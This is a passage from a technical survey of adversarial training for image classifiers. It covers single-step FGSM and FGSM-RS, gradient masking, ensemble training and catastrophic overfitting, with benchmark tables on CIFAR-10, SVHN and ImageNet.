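| Inception v3 | single-step | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
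| Inception ResNet v2 | single-step | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The white-box single step damages both ordinary networks more than any transferred step does, as expected, but the order reverses for both adversarially trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a slight reversal of this kind on MNIST.

The random step raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. The random-step attack also did better than two gradient steps on this model, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. This was not the case for Inception ResNet v2. In the one-input example, the random-step attack ends at a loss of 3 half the time and 2 otherwise, while FGSM always ends at 1.

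Another result is evidence against simple overfitting to the training attack. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% in Inception v4, a separate network without adversarial training, while those computed on the adversarially trained v3 caused 31.1%. Adversarial training had therefore made the perturbations computed on v3 weaker, even against a different network.

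Adding the random step to training as a remedy had mixed results. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way had over 90% accuracy under the random-step attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10 at size 8, Wang and Zhang started FGSM from a uniformly random point during training and raised accuracy under a seven-step attack from 0.0% to 48.0%. The masking returned when they trained with sizes of 12 or 16.

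### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes the perturbations in each batch either from the network in training or from one of several fixed, pre-trained networks. Changing the weights of the network in training can't weaken the attacks that the fixed networks produce. The method can also take less computation than ordinary single-step training, because the fixed networks' gradients have to be computed only once.

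The researchers tested it with 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in the training. The last column below gives the error rate under the most successful attack.

| Inception v3 training | Clean | Own single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
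| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training reduced errors under transferred attacks, with a small loss of clean accuracy. It also reduced the masking. The single step reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss when training used two fixed networks and 18% when it used three, close to the 19% it reached on an ordinary network. But white-box iterative attacks and the random-step attack succeeded about as often as before, so better gradients had made the network's weaknesses easier to find without removing them.

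An ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first out of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under black-box attacks. The researchers then published the model, so later attackers could target it directly. In the final round, one entry randomly changed each image before passing it to this model. It had the best worst-case result of any entry, with an accuracy of 53.6% under its most damaging attack.

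White-box attacks were much more damaging. Mądry and colleagues reported that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for ensemble-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues measured 21.1% accuracy under iterative FGSM of size 4, compared with 9.2% after plain single-step training. Under an optimisation-based attack of the same size, only 6 of 100 test images were still classified correctly.

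Na and colleagues also found a stronger black-box attack, which works because iterative perturbations transfer well between networks with the same kind of training. Their ensemble-trained network kept 77.9% accuracy on iterative examples of size 16 from an ordinary network, but only 55.8% on examples from another ensemble-trained network. The low transfer rates that reassured Kurakin and colleagues are therefore little evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the training method and can train a similar network.

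### Why multi-step training became the standard

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with perturbation sizes of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks overfitted to these examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Wang and Zhang later reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 99.1% accuracy under FGSM, 55.2% on clean images and 0.0% under a seven-step attack. At smaller sizes, Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM reasonable for training because the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. Whether single-step training works thus depends on the perturbation size, and robustness can disappear suddenly above some size.

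Training on PGD examples instead, with seven steps of 2 levels for CIFAR-10, produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by about ten points rather than ninety-nine. Seven-step PGD did less damage when the examples were transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, leaving 64.2% accuracy compared with 50.0% for the white-box attack.

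This contradicted Kurakin and colleagues' experience with iterative training examples. Network size may be part of the reason. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, and their best CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the original design. Their datasets were also much easier than ImageNet.

The 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts at ε = 0.3 is weaker evidence than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 was enough to give an ordinary network similar robustness, with at most 11.4% errors under an iterative attack.

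PGD training also held up when other researchers tested it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 0.031, or about 8/255.

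Na and colleagues' cascade training adds iterative examples generated from an already defended network. It did not rely on masking either, but it kept only 15% accuracy at half that size. Na and colleagues had reported up to 42.5% at size 4 with a five-step attack. Iterative attacks can also be too weak to give reliable results.

Training may not need many attack steps. Wang and Zhang trained one model against attacks with seven steps of 2 levels each and another against attacks with two steps of 8 levels each, both from random starts. Under 100-step PGD, the first model had 47.2% accuracy and the second had 46.2%.

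### What an evaluation must contain

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of misleading gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on perturbation size still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
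- Increasing the perturbation size doesn't make attacks more successful.

These signs are most useful for defences that appear to stop iterative attacks. A network with masked gradients from single-step training may not show the first sign, because iterative attacks defeat it easily. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore adds another sign, a large difference in accuracy between single-step and stronger attacks. Both single-step methods it tested at a training size of 16/255 showed this difference.

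*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for its method. Accuracy was 76.31% under one step of PGD, 43.65% under 20 steps and 59.17% under a transferred attack. As the perturbation size increased from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy under 20 steps fell to 0%. Sampling 100 random points around each image that had survived PGD produced no adversarial examples. The method passes. The drop of almost 33 points between one step and 20 would be a warning if the single step had the full length of 8/255, but a shorter step would be weak against any network.

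A defence can pass all five checks for gradient obfuscation without being robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one such defence, which adds random noise inside the network and fails when the attack averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

A credible evaluation of single-step training therefore needs, at a minimum:

1. A stated norm and perturbation size, with attacks that use the full size.
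2. A white-box multi-step attack with random restarts, run until further steps no longer reduce accuracy.
3. Transferred attacks, including some from a network with the same kind of training.
4. Results at increasing sizes, until accuracy reaches zero. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier claim of 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, which cannot reflect real robustness because a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.
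5. An attack adapted to any unusual part of the defence, such as randomness.

Robust accuracy measured with any set of attacks, even AutoAttack, is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack refutes the defence.

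## At what perturbation size does training collapse?

By the late 2010s, most researchers had dismissed single-step training as ineffective at the perturbation sizes used in benchmarks. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020 by using a random starting point, which Wang and Zhang had tried earlier. They also named the sudden failure that limits the method "catastrophic overfitting".

Wong and colleagues started from "free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Free training uses each batch of images several times in a row, and each gradient computation updates both the weights and the perturbation. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. Models trained this way resisted PGD, although each perturbation update is a full FGSM step. A perturbation computed for other images is unlikely to suit the new ones, so Wong and colleagues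 guessed that any non-zero start would help.

### FGSM from a random point

FGSM-RS computes the perturbation δ for an image x as follows:

1. Draw a starting point η, with each coordinate uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each coordinate of the result to between −ε and ε.

In one line, with ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input:

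δ = clip( η + α·sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

Wong and colleagues recommend a step size α of 1.25ε. With α = ε, only about half the coordinates end at the limit, because the others start too far in the direction opposite the step. The share rises to about 62% with α = 1.25ε and to 100% with α = 2ε.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The last column is accuracy under PGD-50-10.

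| Training | Step size α | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM-RS | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

"Fast Is Better than Free" describes FGSM-RS as being as effective as PGD training. It did match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but PGD training with the same modern learning-rate schedule was 4.6 points better. On ImageNet, FGSM-RS matched free training at 2/255 (43.4% against 43.3%) and came within a point of it at 4/255 (30.2% against 31.1%). It took 12 hours to train, compared with 52 for free training.

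Many earlier defences had only appeared robust, so Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which proves that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-RS network and 96.7% for a network trained with PGD. This is much stronger evidence than surviving an attack, but the method was too slow for ε = 0.3 or for larger networks.

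Wong et al. also trained with the earlier random-step attack of Tramèr et al., which takes two half-length steps. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the whole ball raised the average to 72.9%, and adding a full-length step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### What happens during a collapse

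Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 for 30 epochs, taking their measurements on test images. For most of the run, FGSM was nearly as damaging as PGD: the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image became almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

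The usual training figures can make the collapse look like progress. Training loss is measured on FGSM examples, so it improves, and clean accuracy often improves too. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison at 8/255, the collapsed FGSM networks finished with 85.2% clean accuracy, against 81.9% for networks trained with ten-step PGD. The surest check takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping in time kept robust accuracy at 38.9% in the plain FGSM run, but left clean accuracy at 71.1%.

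Once a network has collapsed it rarely recovers without intervention, according to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Robustness can also decline slowly, including in multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, called this robust overfitting. In their example at 8/255, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

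Robustness on the training images distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network becomes more robust on those images and less robust on new ones, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it loses its robustness to PGD on both.

Single-step training can suffer robust overfitting without collapsing. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the long schedule of Rice and colleagues, using a noisier variant of FGSM that avoids the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-50-10 peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%. This twelve-point drop over many epochs is serious, but it has a different remedy from collapse, in which accuracy falls to zero within one or two epochs.

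### The limits on CIFAR-10

Three studies trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the same L∞ perturbation size for training and testing.

| Study | Schedule | Plain FGSM | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 30 epochs | works up to 6/255 | works up to 9/255, 0% at 10/255 |
| de Jorge and colleagues (even sizes only) | 30 epochs | works at 6/255, 0% at 8/255 | works at 8/255, 0% at 10/255 |
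| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 200 epochs | collapses at 8/255 | works up to 8/255 |

The results agree to within about one pixel level. They differ only in the limit for FGSM-RS, which is 9/255 in one study and 8/255 in another. The most likely reason is the training schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls back to zero within 30 epochs, and they suggest that this can act as a form of early stopping. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the learning rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs before cutting it tenfold, and cut it again at epoch 150. Their plain FGSM network collapsed around epoch 13, so a long run at a high learning rate leaves many epochs in which training can collapse.

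Other results also suggest that the schedule matters. de Jorge and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which longer schedules made FGSM-RS more likely to collapse. They also tested Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, a penalty on low gradient alignment, under the long schedule. The default strength for 8/255 no longer prevented collapse, and they had to triple it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse with their penalty in runs of up to 200 epochs, so the number of epochs is probably not the whole explanation.

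Whether training collapses depends on the step size as well as ε. With ε fixed at 8/255, Wong and colleagues found that the robustness of FGSM-RS networks improved as the step grew to 10/255, then fell to 0% for steps above 11/255. A limit on ε is therefore incomplete without the step size, since training with steps of 1.25ε may collapse at a smaller ε than training with steps of ε.

Comparing the two methods at equal ε also slightly favors FGSM-RS, because its perturbations are shorter. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, a step of 1.25ε from a random start produces a perturbation whose typical Euclidean length is about 0.89 times that of a plain FGSM step. FGSM-RS at 9/255 therefore trains on perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM at 8/255. Plain FGSM already fails at 8/255, so shorter perturbations don't fully explain why FGSM-RS collapses only at a larger ε.

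### Chance near the limit

The limit is better thought of as a range of perturbation sizes than a single value, because runs at the same size can end differently. When de Jorge and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with plain FGSM at 6/255, robust accuracy averaged 10.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. This is consistent with one run keeping robust accuracy a little over 30% and two losing nearly all of it. For a wider network on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation size, the average was 38.7% and the standard deviation 26.5 points, consistent with two runs staying robust and one collapsing.

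Near the limit, some runs collapse and others don't, so an average over runs can differ from every individual result. One successful run is also poor evidence that a perturbation size is safe. Pan's 2026 runs without weight resets were just as unpredictable, and only half of them collapsed.

### Other datasets, other networks and more steps

Training can also collapse with more than one attack step. Two-step PGD training and free training both delay the collapse, but neither prevents it. The table gives the smallest perturbation size, in pixel levels, at which robust accuracy in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments was more than a third below that of ten-step PGD training. The average robust accuracy at that size is in brackets. They tested only even sizes, so the true limits may be up to two levels lower.

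| Images and network | FGSM | FGSM-RS | Free | Two-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 12 (23%) | 14 (23%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 6 (39%) | 8 (0%) | 12 (0%) | 14 (21%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 6 (11%) | 8 (0%) | 12 (6%) | 14 (11%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 6 (0%) | 8 (0%) | 10 (3%) | 14 (0%) |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4 (14%) | 6 (0.1%) | 8 (0%) | 8 (21%) |

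Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at any size tested, up to 16/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 12/255 on SVHN. Its robust accuracy declined smoothly, from 51.3% at 8/255 to 32.2% at 16/255 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

De Jorge and colleagues write that FGSM-RS fails on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Their results support this only for the wider network, since the ResNet-18 kept 46.1% robust accuracy at that size.

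SVHN has the lowest limits, although its images have the same number of pixels as CIFAR-10's. The studies disagree on the SVHN results. At 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all their methods, including plain FGSM, still performed about equally well, but de Jorge and colleagues measured 13.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 47.3% for two-step PGD training and 43.2% for free training, while de Jorge and colleagues reported 20.7% and 0.01%.

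One difference that may explain this is that Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the perturbation size gradually from zero over the first five of 15 epochs in their SVHN runs, which meant less training at full size. They did this to keep the network from predicting the same class for every image. Plain FGSM and FGSM-RS still had no robustness at 8/255.

Even with this precaution, free training at 12/255 produced networks that gave every SVHN image the same label. Their accuracy was 18.5% with or without an attack. Catastrophic overfitting leaves clean accuracy high, so this is a different failure, though a table that reports only robust accuracy can hide the difference.

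The perturbation size at which training collapses also depends on the network's design. In several of the comparisons above, the wider network collapsed at smaller perturbations than the ResNet-18. A VGG-16 network, which lacks the shortcut connections of the ResNet family, did better. Plain FGSM training still gave it 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.07% at 10/255. Its clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 82.6% between those two sizes, whereas a larger training perturbation normally lowers clean accuracy. A network does not have to be large or deep to collapse, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters.

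### Opposite results on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a random start either raises the perturbation size at which training collapses or barely changes it. On ImageNet, two studies found opposite effects of a random start at size 6/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Training | Study | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
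| FGSM | de Jorge and colleagues | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| FGSM-RS | de Jorge and colleagues | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |

Both groups started from Wong and colleagues' 15-epoch recipe, which resizes images to 160 pixels in the first phase and 352 in the second, and uses whole images in the third. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the resizing. Their FGSM-RS run collapsed around epoch 3, during the first phase. De Jorge and colleagues left the resizing out to avoid storing two more copies of ImageNet.

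The change in recipe probably contributes to the lower accuracies that de Jorge and colleagues report at 2/255 and 4/255. Image size could shift the limit for both methods, but it's hard to see why it would reverse their order, since each group trained both methods on the same images.

Step size could also explain why FGSM-RS did not collapse. Plain FGSM by definition takes the full step of ε. On ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues give step sizes only for their own noisier method, which used 4/255 when ε was 6/255. If they shortened the FGSM-RS step in the same way, that alone could have prevented collapse.

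Chance alone may explain the reversal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs because of the computation required, and they leave the result as an open question. De Jorge and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for ImageNet either. If 6/255 is close to the limit, single runs could easily come out in either order, as the CIFAR results show.

In both studies, neither method collapses at 2/255 or 4/255, and Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS networks did not collapse at those sizes either. At 6/255, either method can fail. Ranking them would require several runs of each, with the same image sizes and reported step sizes.

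## Does a model trained at one perturbation size resist other sizes?

An attacker doesn't have to use the perturbation size that a network was trained on. For each image, let r be the size of the smallest L∞ perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, with r = 0 if the network already misclassifies the clean image. Against a perfect attack of size ε, robust accuracy is the share of images with r greater than ε.

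The share of inputs on which a network is robust cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. A network that is truly robust at 8/255 is therefore at least as robust at 4/255. Robustness at one size does not guarantee robustness at larger sizes, so protection beyond the training size has to be measured.

### Attacks larger than the training size

In logistic regression, r is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, and the loss on an example perturbed at training size ε is

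log(1 + e^(−‖w‖₁(r − ε)))

At r = ε the loss is still 0.69, so training keeps increasing r somewhat beyond the training size, but this effect soon fades as r grows. Suppose ‖w‖₁ is 1 per pixel level and r is 10 levels. The loss is 0.13 when training at size 8 but only 0.0025 when training at size 4, so at size 4 the example has almost no influence on the weights. Training should therefore protect somewhat against attacks larger than the training size, but less than training at the larger size would.

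Deep networks behave in much the same way if training hasn't collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at several perturbation sizes, without early stopping, and tested them across a range of sizes. Networks trained with smaller perturbations kept some robustness to much larger ones.

Plain FGSM can do better when trained below the test size than at it. With early stopping, training with steps of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 36.4% for steps of 8/255. Ten-step PGD training at 8/255 did better still, with 50.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the shortfall beyond the training size to the fact that training never includes the largest perturbations the test allows. Using a single step probably accounts for some of the gap with PGD too, since N-FGSM, a variant of FGSM with stronger noise, reached only 48.1%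 when de Jorge and colleagues trained it at the full 8/255.

The gap matters more at large sizes, where neither stopping early nor training at a smaller size works well for plain FGSM and FGSM-RS, unless another change to the training prevents the collapse. FGSM-RS collapses at 16/255, and stopping training before the collapse left 22.2% robust accuracy at that size, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Training at a size small enough to avoid the collapse leaves more of the target ball outside the range used in training. In the 200-epoch runs of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, plain FGSM avoided the collapse only with steps of 5/255 or less.

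### Attacks smaller than the training size

Smaller attacks should be harmless to a network that resists larger ones. Yet a collapsed network can classify an image correctly, classify it correctly again after a full FGSM step, and get it wrong at a point between the two. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, called this decision boundary distortion and measured it as follows:

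1. Keep only the images that the network classifies correctly both without a perturbation and after the full step ε·sign(g).
2. For each of these images, test 100 points along the line between the two versions.
3. Report the share of these images that the network gets wrong at one or more of those points.

During training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this share stayed at zero for two multi-step methods. For FGSM-RS it rose at epoch 22, just as accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped. Between epochs 45 and 72 the distortion disappeared and robustness came back. Then the distortion returned, robustness fell again, and the network never recovered. A collapsed network can therefore regain robustness without intervention, but the recovery may not last.

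This is consistent with the smaller perturbation ball lying inside the larger one. The short perturbation that fools the network is also allowed at 8/255, so the network isn't robust at 8/255 either. The full-length single-step attack just misses the error.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested a network trained with plain FGSM against FGSM perturbations of different lengths. Before the collapse, longer perturbations reduced accuracy more. After it, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255, and rose again as the perturbation grew. In Teymourian and colleagues' example, accuracy dropped at a similar size, 2/255.

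Their batch-by-batch record is harder to reconcile with the idea that distortion causes the collapse. Over roughly 250 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero while accuracy under FGSM perturbations of every length rose. The short FGSM perturbations became the most damaging only after that. In this run, at least, the weak interval along the FGSM direction looks more like a later stage of the collapse than its start.

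Not every collapsed network has the weak interval, either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest class boundary, then moves just past it. This training collapsed too, but the training attack failed because its perturbations had shrunk, and longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones.

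Multi-step attacks also find shorter perturbations after a collapse. Kim and colleagues saw the average change made by seven-step PGD decrease. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same for another multi-step attack, on a network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. The length of the perturbations can reveal a collapse even when the attack is too weak to show it in the accuracy. A two-step version of the same attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, but its perturbations still became shorter.

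### Checking intermediate sizes during training

Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the direction of the single step but chooses its length separately for each image:

1. Compute the FGSM-RS perturbation δ with a step of 1.25ε.
2. Classify the image at c evenly spaced points, x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the point nearest the clean image that the network gets wrong. If the clean image itself is wrong, train on that.
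4. If every point is classified correctly, train on x + δ.

The checks need forward passes but no extra gradients. If forward and backward passes count equally, FGSM-RS needs four passes per update, two-step PGD training needs six, and this method needs 4 + c, where c is the number of checkpoints. With three checkpoints, this method should therefore be slower than two-step PGD training, but in practice it was slightly faster. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs at 8/255.

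| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Three checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The remedy prevented the collapse, but robustness on test images was modest. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was close to 100% on the training images, so there was clearly a lot of robust overfitting. The long training schedule doesn't fully explain the modest robustness. In 30-epoch runs, de Jorge and colleagues measured 33.0% for this method and 46.1% for an FGSM-RS network that had not collapsed. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports a similar gap, 33.7% against 45.1%.

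The choice of training point is a likely cause. The shortest perturbation that causes an error usually doesn't have the highest loss, and an image the network already misclassifies isn't perturbed at all. The hardest images therefore get the weakest attacks, which would explain both the high clean accuracy and the low robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the method still collapsed at large perturbation sizes, even with twice as many checkpoints as Kim and colleagues had tested.

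### Training at a larger size than the test

One possible safety margin is to train against larger attacks than expected. De Jorge and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with the test size fixed at 8/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4%, 0.0% | 80.6%, 0.0% | 77.1%, 0.0% |
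| FGSM-RS | 84.1%, 46.1% | 65.2%, 0.0% | 76.7%, 0.0% |
| Free training | 78.4%, 46.0% | 73.9%, 32.4% | 71.6%, 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' checkpoints | 89.0%, 33.0% | 88.4%, 27.4% | 90.5%, 9.3% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.6%, 47.1% | 78.1%, 46.4% | 75.4%, 45.6% |
| MultiGrad | 82.3%, 47.3% | 75.3%, 50.0% | 71.4%, 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 81.9%, 48.1% | 73.3%, 50.6% | 61.3%, 46.7% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6%, 48.1% | 71.5%, 50.2% | 63.2%, 46.5% |

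(GradAlign is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty on low gradient alignment. ZeroGrad leaves the coordinates with the smallest slopes unchanged, and MultiGrad does the same where gradients at several random points disagree in sign.)

Training with FGSM-RS at 12/255 instead of 8/255 reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.1% to zero. The training size determines whether a network collapses, and a collapsed network has no robustness at 12/255 to carry over to 8/255.

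Free training at 12/255 had a mean of 32.4% and a standard deviation of 22.9 points, which is what two runs at 48.6% and one at zero would give. The larger training size probably helped the runs that did not fail a little, but one in three fell to zero.

When training did not collapse, training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy by two or three points for GradAlign, MultiGrad and N-FGSM, but lowered clean accuracy by seven to nine points. GradAlign and N-FGSM models trained at 16/255 were less robust at the test size than those trained at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that, considering clean accuracy as well, all the methods did best when the training and test sizes matched.

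The N-FGSM row shows why the gain reverses. As the training size grew, the network classified fewer clean images correctly, although a larger share of those stayed correct under the attack at 8/255. That share was about 60% after training at 8/255, 70% after training at 12/255 and 74% after training at 16/255.

Allowing training perturbations to exceed the nominal ε can improve robustness at ε. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with FGSM-RS at ε = 8/255 but left out the clipping step, so individual pixel values could change by up to 16/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.6% to 47.6%.

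### Random and rising sizes

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a fixed perturbation size protected their ImageNet networks only at that size, so they drew sizes at random. They used a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 pixel levels, ignoring the sign and cutting the distribution off at 16. The average size is then about 5.8 levels, and more than 70% of the perturbations are smaller than 8.

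Training with random perturbation sizes removed the network's dependence on one step length, and accuracy under single-step attacks was almost the same from size 2 to size 16. True robust accuracy should drop substantially over that range, so a flat curve is a warning sign. The network was not robust, since iterative attacks still defeated it.

Random sizes worked much better in a later experiment. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied the FGSM-RS perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. With a ResNet-18, this prevented the collapse at every size they tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and gave better robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' checkpoints. The two experiments differ in dataset, network, starting point and the label the attack used, so it's hard to say why only the later one produced robustness to multi-step attacks.

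Training can also begin with small perturbations and gradually increase them. Kim and colleagues' checkpoint method does this automatically. Early on, the network misclassifies most clean images, so most training images get no perturbation. As the network improves, the average perturbation grows.

To test whether the growth alone prevented collapse, they recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as ε for every image in an FGSM-RS run. That run still collapsed. Both runs had the same average size in every epoch, so the way the checkpoints divided that size among the images prevented the collapse in the original run. A gradual increase in ε can still help with other failures, such as the single-class predictions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion wanted to avoid on SVHN.

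### A separate size for each image

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by their average gradient norm and trained FGSM-RS networks on different subsets. No network collapsed with ε = 8/255 and steps of 10/255. As they lengthened the steps, the networks trained on images with large gradient norms collapsed first.

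Their method, ATAS, gives such images shorter steps. The step size for image i is

αᵢ = γ / (c + √vᵢ)

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared L2 norm of the image's gradient, γ sets the overall scale and c keeps the step from becoming too large. The attack computes the gradient anyway, so the rule adds almost no training time. When the researchers applied it to FGSM-RS with a wide network, the average step was 10.8/255 and training did not collapse. A long average step is evidently safe if the most sensitive images get short ones.

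ATAS varies the step size between images but uses the same limit ε for all of them. With a random start, a short step would keep some images from reaching the edge of the ε-ball. The full method therefore starts from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch, so several short steps can add up to the full size. The checkpoints were trained without carrying perturbations over between epochs, so an image gets a short perturbation for as long as it stays easy to fool.

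Training can still collapse when each image gets its own perturbation size. One-step DeepFool also sets the size per image, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that it collapsed at 8/255, though not at 6/255. DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary from the gradient at the clean image, so a misleading gradient can produce a harmless perturbation. The checkpoints test the network's actual predictions, which may be why they work better at 8/255.

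### Clean accuracy and the limits of size

Training with large perturbations lowers accuracy even when training does not collapse. The table shows de Jorge and colleagues' N-FGSM results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained and tested at the same perturbation size.

| Size | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.4% | 67.1% |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| 12/255 | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| 16/255 | 63.2% | 27.7% |
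| 20/255 | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 24/255 | 40.2% | 15.3% |

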